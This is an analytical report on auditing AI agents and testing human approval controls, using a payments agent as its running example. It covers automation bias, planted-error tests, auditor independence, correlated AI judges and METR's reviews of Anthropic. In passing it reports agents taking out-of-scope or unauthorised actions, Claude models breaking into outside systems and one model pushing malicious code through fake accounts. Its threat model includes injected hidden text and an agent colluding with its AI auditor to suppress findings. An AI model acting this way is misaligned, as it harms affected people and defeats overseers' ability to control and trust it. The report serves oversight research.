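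The objection to tolerance ranges is that some failures are unacceptable however rare they are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. They also argue that requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

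The objection is right about payments to unverified accounts, but setting the tolerance at zero does not make the failure rate zero, and no number of successful tests can prove that it is. Where a precise rule can replace the agent's judgement, the company should have software make the decision instead, as in the software version of the bank-detail check. If a payment still reaches an unverified account, the auditor should treat that single payment as a control failure and look for the cause in the code, the supplier's record or a route that bypasses the tool.

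## Whether human approval works as a control

Companies usually have a person approve an agent's action first when software can't easily judge whether the action makes sense, such as a $14,000 order for copier paper just before the company closes an office. IMDA recommends approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments, permanently deleting data or sending messages. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work.

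The case for approving an agent's actions beforehand is strongest when a mistake is hard to undo, such as a payment to a fraudster. The approver may also know something the agent doesn't, for example that the company is in a dispute with a supplier.

An ordinary approval log shows the same name and time whether or not the manager opened the documents. UWCISA (2026), an assurance research centre at the University of Waterloo, argues in a commentary on COSO's guidance that the human reviewer is the control, not a formality. An auditor therefore has to test the review as well as the signature. Testing reviews was difficult even before agents existed. In an alert to auditors, PCAOB (2013) listed tests of managers' reviews among the areas where its inspection reports had frequently cited significant deficiencies.

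### Over-trust in automated advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. Refusing a payment often takes extra effort too, because the approver has to find out what went wrong, while approving it takes one click.

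Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

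Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Half could consult ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. This group scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for those who could consult unaltered advice.

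Human approval may work better when the screen shows how reliable the AI's recommendations are. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

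Finance staff who approve their own department's payments may be less prone to over-trusting AI than the participants in some experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine with it used paid online workers who had no stake in the result.

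### How people supervise agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. Nearly all of them allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome, but they also approved about a third of the other six, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting a work file. Participants reported a high level of control whichever permission system they used, so a company can't rely on approvers' impressions of how much control they have.

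Confidence was a poor guide to correctness among programmers too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on the ones they got wrong.

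A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an approver who has just caught a bad invoice may soon become less careful again.

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Anthropic's coding agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

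Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. A finance manager with a budget to protect might do better. The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been approving requests more quickly from the start.

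### What a high approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests in ordinary use. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

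Automatic approval can let agents do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval requests didn't explain what a command would do. Some reports involved both problems.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, though, because most requests may deserve approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a separate AI agent reviews a coding agent's riskier actions. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within technical limits and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%. It may have been too lenient, since it missed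 about 10% of the overeager actions in a separate test, but fatigue and boredom can't explain its high approval rate.

Suppose ten of every 1,000 payment requests are wrong. A perfect approver would approve 99%, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. An auditor could hardly tell them apart by their approval rates, so the auditor would need to know which requests they should have refused.

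In the same Anthropic data, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some of these rejections may only be requests for changes, but people seem to read plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands.

### Testing the design of an approval

An auditor tests the design by asking whether a conscientious approver could catch a bad request. The table applies four conditions to the payments agent.

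| The approver needs | Test | Example of a design failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Open a request as an approver would, and look for the three documents and earlier payments to the supplier | The screen shows only the amount and the word "matched" |
| Time | Time a careful review, and multiply by the number of requests on a busy day | Twenty requests need two hours, but the approver has 30 minutes |
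| Skill | Have the approver explain a few difficult matches | The approver can't tell whether 24 cartons contain 120 reams |
| Authority | Refuse a request in a test copy, and ask what happened after recent refusals | The agent can send a refused request to another approver until someone accepts it |

The auditor should not assume that a short approval request gives the reviewer enough information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent builds a file from raw invoice rows and asks to send it to that auditor. A reviewer who sees only the file name and the recipient has no reason to refuse.

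The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on requests like this, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Reviewers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 24% when they saw a screen with the original instructions, the exact action and the earlier steps that led to it. With that screen, the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Most of the improvement came from having more information. It is uncertain whether linking the evidence worked better than listing the same facts chronologically.

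An approver's knowledge of the task may matter more than their experience with AI agents. In the programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the payments agent, this suggests choosing an approver who knows purchasing.

An approver's authority also depends on what the system does when nobody answers, and IMDA recommends that it deny actions by default. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring approvers to write a reason before they approve or reject. This would make it harder to approve without thinking, although approvers could still paste the same sentence every time.

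### Testing approvals in operation

Even with a good screen and enough time, approvers may stop reading what they approve. An auditor can use review times and refusal rates, which IMDA advises organisations to track, to decide where to look. A four-second approval of a 12-page invoice is suspicious, but a ten-minute one may only mean that the approver was away from the desk. The auditor should also trace later corrections, such as refunds and recovered duplicate payments, back to the original approvals, although this reveals only the mistakes that somebody found.

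The auditor can estimate how many errors approvers miss by planting known errors in the queue. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a similar trial in which 522 academic peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors.

The test must not cause the harm that approval is meant to prevent. In Anthropic's experiment, the vendor changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. In the payments system, internal auditors could give the payment tool a hidden list of planted requests, and the tool would block those payments whatever the approver decided. The auditors should check that the block works before they plant any requests. The company should tell approvers that it runs such tests, but not when.

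Suppose internal auditors plant 40 errors among the year's 412 genuine requests, and the approvers catch 31, or 78%. Because the approvers missed nine, the formula for a sample without failures doesn't apply. An exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 89%. If the agent sent ten similar errors for approval, the company should expect between one and four to get through.

If the company decided beforehand that approvers must catch at least 90%, the control failed, because the whole interval is below 90%. If it required 70%, the result is inconclusive, because the interval includes 70%. A larger test with the same catch rate, 155 out of 200, would give an interval of about 71% to 83% and meet the 70% requirement.

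The auditors also need to know which errors the approvers missed.

| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught |
|---|---|---|
| The price is higher than on the order | 10 | 10 |
| The warehouse received fewer goods than the supplier billed | 10 | 9 |
| The invoice comes from a different supplier | 10 | 8 |
| The company has already paid the invoice under another number | 10 | 4 |

Two-thirds of the misses were duplicate invoices. With only ten duplicates tested, the true catch rate for them could be from 12% to 74%, but the auditors still have good reason to check the approval screen. If it doesn't show earlier payments, the approvers had little chance of recognising a duplicate, and the company needs to fix the screen before it blames them.

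The 78% covers only the kinds of error that the auditors thought to plant, and real ones may be subtler. Planted errors also made up about one in eleven requests, probably far more than usual, which may have kept the approvers alert. If one person handled most of the missed cases, the results aren't independent and the interval is too narrow. The auditors should also report how many correct requests the approvers refused, since someone who refused everything would catch all 40 errors.

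The amount of money at risk depends on how many wrong requests the agent sends, as well as on the catch rate. If the agent sends three wrong requests a year, fewer than one will get through on average. If it sends 100, about 22 will, and the company should improve the agent's matching before training the approvers.

### Fewer approvals, hard limits or later review

One remedy is to require approval only for important decisions. The best argument for this is that attention is limited, so a manager who sees two requests a day can examine both. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this approach for the company's coding agent, which takes low-risk actions without approval within technical limits but stops for review before riskier ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox,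 an isolated area of the computer, cut approval requests by 84%.

But nobody sees a dangerous request that the system has classed as routine. Fewer requests also don't guarantee more careful decisions. In another of Yan's groups, participants wrote their own rules for what the agent could do, and the average number of requests fell from 18 to about 11. Yet they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The comparison isn't fully random, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, but it is still a reason to test approvers again after reducing their workload.

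A company can also replace approvals with hard limits, such as the payment tool's blocks on duplicates and unverified accounts, or a cap on each day's total. The tool applies these limits consistently, however many payments it handles. But someone has to maintain them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Hard limits also block legitimate payments, such as an urgent repair bill, and if staff can override them, the company again depends on a person's judgement.

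Reviewing payments after they are made does not delay them. The reviewer can wait for a less busy time, repeat the match from the original documents and compare payments across several months, which makes split orders and duplicates easier to see. But the money has already gone, so later review is more suitable for small payments to regular suppliers, who will usually return an overpayment or deduct it from the next bill.

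People miss errors in finished work too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company used an agent for several tasks at once, including comparing aquarium ticket prices. Ten of the 12 price comparisons were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of the users noticed.

The payments company would probably do best to combine the remedies. Software can block duplicate payments and unverified accounts, which leaves the approver more time to consider whether a large purchase makes sense. An accountant can review a sample of the small payments each month. Even Anthropic, whose automated check did much better than its testers, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

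## How independent the auditor must be

If internal auditors plant 40 errors in a finance department's approval queue and the approvers miss nine, the auditors have to tell the finance director. That is easier if the director has no say over their pay, and easier still if they work for another firm. But an outside firm would need time to learn which errors are worth planting.

Internal auditors have the advantage of knowing the company and already being there. They know that the paper supplier bills in cartons, and they can look into a strange payment the same afternoon because they have access to the accounting system. They can also test a new version of the agent before its release. An outside auditor who visits once a year might not find a fault until months later.

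Internal auditors are still employees, though. Reporting to the board protects them from the finance director, but the board may also want good news, for example when the company is about to borrow money. Even an honest internal report may therefore not persuade the lender. An outside firm has other clients and a reputation to protect, but it also faces pressure because the company usually chooses it, pays it and can replace it the next year.

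A company can have its internal auditors do most of the testing and pay an outside firm to repeat some of it. But both may use AI to test the agent, and an AI auditor can have the same weaknesses as the agent, no matter which of them runs it.

### Three kinds of independence

Under professional codes, independence depends on personal and financial relationships, and an auditor either has it or doesn't. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading it from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components (such as the model, the tools and the hosting) the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence undetected. The table gives the first two scales.

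| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared technical components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company engages and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud |
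| 3 | An auditor whom another party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the agent's own model to read the agent's account of its work, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets 0. If a vendor won't disclose which model its product uses, the grade for components can't exceed 1.

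The scale for control fits internal audit poorly. An audit team that reports to the board is outside the finance department's reporting line but still part of the same organisation. Ghanem and Al-Bander give internal audit a 1, which seems low for a team backed by a strong board and about right for one whose budget the finance director sets.

The scale for components matters mainly when the auditor uses AI, because a person who redoes a match from the original documents shares none of the agent's components.

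### Why nine AI judges can count as two

Suppose the payments agent misses 10% of faults, and so does an AI auditor that checks its work. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a fault only 1% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, both will miss 10%, and the auditor adds nothing. In general:

probability that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of faults each one misses, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

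The same correlation limits what a company gains by adding auditors. The average of *n* unrelated results has a variance of *v*/*n*, where *v* is the variance of one result. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. The effective number of independent auditors, *n*_eff, is the number of unrelated ones whose average would have the same variance:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones. Putting *n* = 9 and *n*_eff = 2 into the formula gives 1 + 8*ρ* = 4.5, so *ρ* is about 0.44. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.3 independent ones. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults (*p* = 10%), two reviewers with this correlation would both miss 4.9%. The second would therefore catch about half of the faults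 the first missed, whereas an independent reviewer would catch 90% of them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the figure as only indicative because Kohli's judges rated AI outputs and did not audit agents. The figure still suggests that buying a model from another vendor reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

Reviewers with nothing in common can also fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson examined 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, the agent, the AI auditor and a human accountant could all misread a smudged delivery note.

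Researchers don't know whether a large panel of similar auditors would catch nearly every fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume in their model that some faults escape all auditors that share a component, so nine auditors together would miss 4.6% of faults, only slightly less than two auditors would. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, showed that the same data also fit a pattern in which nine auditors would miss only 0.9%. Researchers would need to test at least three auditors together to tell the two patterns apart.

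### One procurement agent, seven audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to an imaginary procurement agent that, like the payments agent, matches invoices to orders and goods receipts. They consider four faults that the agent has already missed or hidden:

- hidden text in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress an exception
- a supplier sends a duplicate invoice with altered payment details
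- an operator changes the log of exceptions afterwards
- the agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to suppress a finding

The chance that an audit reveals a fault is the product of three probabilities: that the fault left a record the auditor can examine, that the auditor catches it, and that someone reports it. In this probability model, an internal team using an AI auditor from the agent's own model family would have a 9.9% chance of catching the hidden text and a 60% chance of reporting it, or 5.9% overall. An outside firm with separate technology and attested records from protected hardware would have an 85.9% chance of catching it and a 90% chance of reporting it, or 77.3% overall.

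The table gives each audit's result for the fault it is least likely to reveal, since an attacker would choose that one.

| Audit | Grades for control, components and evidence | Overall grade | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
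| Internal team, separate technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk uses | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, separate technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

These percentages are estimates, and Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the main inputs rather than measuring them. For example, they assumed a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, and that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. When the inputs vary over ranges they consider plausible, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% figure also depends on a generous assumption about how different the outside firm's technology is, and falls to 45.8% without it.

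The 5.9% also leaves out anything the internal auditors find themselves, because the model covers only whether they report what their AI auditor found. An internal auditor who adds up payments from the bank's list, as on the earlier test sheet, could do much better.

The zeros are more robust than the other figures because they don't depend on these percentages, but they come from the provider's logs, which an operator can rewrite without leaving a trace.

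### Where the lowest grade misleads

The argument for using the lowest grade is that one weakness can ruin an audit. Someone who controls the auditor can get a favourable opinion however good the records are, and altered records can mislead an auditor nobody controls. An average would hide such a weakness. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the possible combinations of grades with the model's worst-case results and found that the average overrated the audit in 92% of combinations, while the lowest grade did so in 27%.

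But the rule also ranks two of the audits in the table in the wrong order. The internal team with separate technology and attested records has an overall grade of 1, and the proposed minimum for high-risk uses has a grade of 2, yet the internal team does better by 51.6% to 45.8%. Its strength in components and evidence outweighs its weaker independence from management, so a regulator that accepted only grade 2 would reject the better audit.

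Audits with the same overall grade can also differ widely. Those with a grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the worst case. The three scales have no common unit, so a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence may not offer equal protection, and splitting one level into two would change some grades even if the audits stayed the same.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge all this. They ask auditors to publish all three grades, not just the lowest, and propose setting the minimum grades by planting faults in real agents. They also acknowledge that their model ignores false alarms, so it always makes more auditing look better. Until better data exist, the lowest grade is most useful for showing a company which weakness to fix first.

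### AI systems as auditors

The Swiss Federal Audit Office has begun using AI agents in its own work. Willig and Schreyer (2026), in *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce*, draw on that experience to argue that public auditors can no longer treat agents as a distant concern. They cite an estimate by the four largest accounting firms that agents will contribute 20–30% of a typical financial audit by 2029. The firms are forecasting their own business, but even at half that share, anything the agents routinely miss would matter to anyone who relies on an audit.

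Auditors do not always know how well their tools work. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest British audit firms and found that none formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality.

The main argument for AI auditors is how much they can read. Anthropic used one to investigate the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first search flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 85 working years.

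Anthropic's first search was less thorough because the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It relied on an AI agent to find transcripts of tests with possible internet access, and the agent missed some. Anthropic noticed this in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the AI safety organisation, and those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Any search tool could have missed transcripts in this way.

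The larger search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. This is good evidence that Claude can recognise incidents of a known kind, but weaker evidence about misconduct that a Claude model would not recognise as such, because the reviewer and the models under review belong to the same family. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which deserves little weight for the same reason. The review may point out gaps in the argument, but it isn't an independent opinion.

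One AI system can test another, but the company should count its results as evidence, not as the audit opinion. Ghanem and Al-Bander would have a named person sign the opinion and give that person authority to withhold it. For the payments agent, the auditors could use ordinary code to compare amounts and account numbers, and a model from a different family to look for invoices where the agent's judgement seems doubtful. They should test the auditing model as they tested the human approvers, with planted faults and correct invoices.

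An auditing agent also needs limits of its own. The people who run the payments agent should not be able to edit the auditing agent's instructions, because they could then tell it to overlook a wrong payment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A company that uses a payments agent cannot examine how the developer of the underlying model trains and monitors its models. It has to rely on the developer's reports and on any outsiders who can check them. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and the information it could see has varied.

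Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts and other internal material for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a review in March 2026, Anthropic again gave METR non-public evidence and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section on the risks of automating AI research and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the report, so an outside reviewer can improve a report as well as judge it.

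The review of 20 October 2026 had a narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

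Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also suggested to METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

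These findings are compatible, because a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is weak. The distinction matters for the next model. If the risk is low mainly because current models can't do enough damage, it will rise as models improve unless the safeguards improve too. The review also resembles an audit of documents, in that someone who reads only a report can find gaps in its reasoning but is unlikely to notice a false statement or a control that has stopped running.

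Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October, it announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can still require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

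In November, METR published two assessments based on greater access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. When a reviewer can see the internal data and disagree about a threshold, the review is closer to testing a control than to reading a policy.

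However, more access brought more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competing developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible readings.

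Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

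The objection about authority is strong. Anthropic chose METR and set the terms, so METR would not reach the top grade for control. The social ties are a separate problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale would miss them because it covers who appoints and pays the auditor, but not who the auditor's friends are. However, METR has published conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't want, including under terms that allowed a veto. This doesn't prove that METR would do so every time, but it counts against the claim that its reviews are worthless.

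METR has worked with other developers too. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents.

A second assessor can be useful even when it agrees with the first on the facts. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report from the institute. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both reports found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed on why newer models behaved better.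 The newer models are safer if the cause was better training, but may only look safer if they recognised the test. Someone who read only one report might not have known that the question was open.

### Rules for auditors

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. The law, SB 315, is now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must be audited every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

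The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties under the Act's section on safety frameworks, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks and following it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same two parts. The audit is closer to assurance of a company's controls than to a safety test of a model, so a developer could follow a weak framework exactly and receive a good report.

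The Act's rules on independence are mostly about money. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. The report must name everyone involved, disclose any conflicts of interest, describe the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

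On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, such an auditor would get a 2 for control, because the developer chooses and pays the firm. The audit provisions set no rules for the auditor's AI tools and don't require tamper-evident records. An auditor could comply while using the developer's own model to read logs that the developer could have edited. The duties to have a framework and an audit begin on the same day, so an auditor who starts early in 2028 may have little record of how the controls operated under the Act.

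ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It requires these bodies to be impartial, but Ghanem and Al-Bander find nothing in it about shared technology or who could have altered the evidence. A company that buys from a certified vendor therefore has some protection against a certifier with a stake in the result, but not against one that checks the vendor's agent with the same model the agent runs on.

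Other rules have similar gaps. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditor's relationship with the company. The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, from September 2026, suggests testing by people "independent from the AI project team". A public body could follow that suggestion and lower its estimate of the remaining risk even if its testers used the same model as the system under test.

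In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of leading developers as a whole, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the developer. Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), distinguish audits by how much the auditor can see. Ghanem and Al-Bander present their grades as an addition to these schemes, because an auditor with full access may still be examining invented records. A buyer would learn much more from a report that stated both the auditor's access and the three grades than from the word "independent".

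### Cost, confidentiality and scarce expertise

The cost objection is strongest for small companies. A firm with five finance staff can't afford an outside auditor with separate AI technology and attested records for every agent. In the procurement model, giving the internal team separate technology and better records gave a worst case of 51.6%, compared with 8.9% for hiring an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. The percentages are assumptions, but buying separate technology and better records first is sensible even without them. For the payments agent, the firm could use a short program to compare invoices with orders, and get a statement directly from the bank. Both would cost little and share few of the agent's weaknesses.

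Confidentiality is a better reason to limit what an auditor publishes than what an auditor sees. Anthropic argues that it can't release everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The Illinois law requires the developer to give the auditor access to all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, or insist that the review take place on its premises. Such restrictions can slow an auditor down, and a ban on notes would make it hard for anyone to check the work later. The developer may also redact the published report, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality allows, and keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years.

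The shortage of expertise is harder to deal with because it makes it difficult to find independent auditors. Anthropic expects evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. People who know this have often worked at AI companies or have friends there, which is partly why METR has the ties that Gyges objects to. Access alone doesn't solve this problem, and EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also considers expertise and repeatable tests important. Repeatable tests would let a few experts design audits for a larger group of less specialised auditors to carry out.

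The shortage is less serious for agents that do ordinary office work, because many accountants can tell whether a company paid the same invoice twice, while few people can judge whether a new model is hiding its abilities. An audit team for the payments agent needs someone who understands purchasing, someone who can read the payment tool's code, and occasional help from a specialist in AI testing. The specialist could come from another company's internal audit department, as long as neither company supplies the other.
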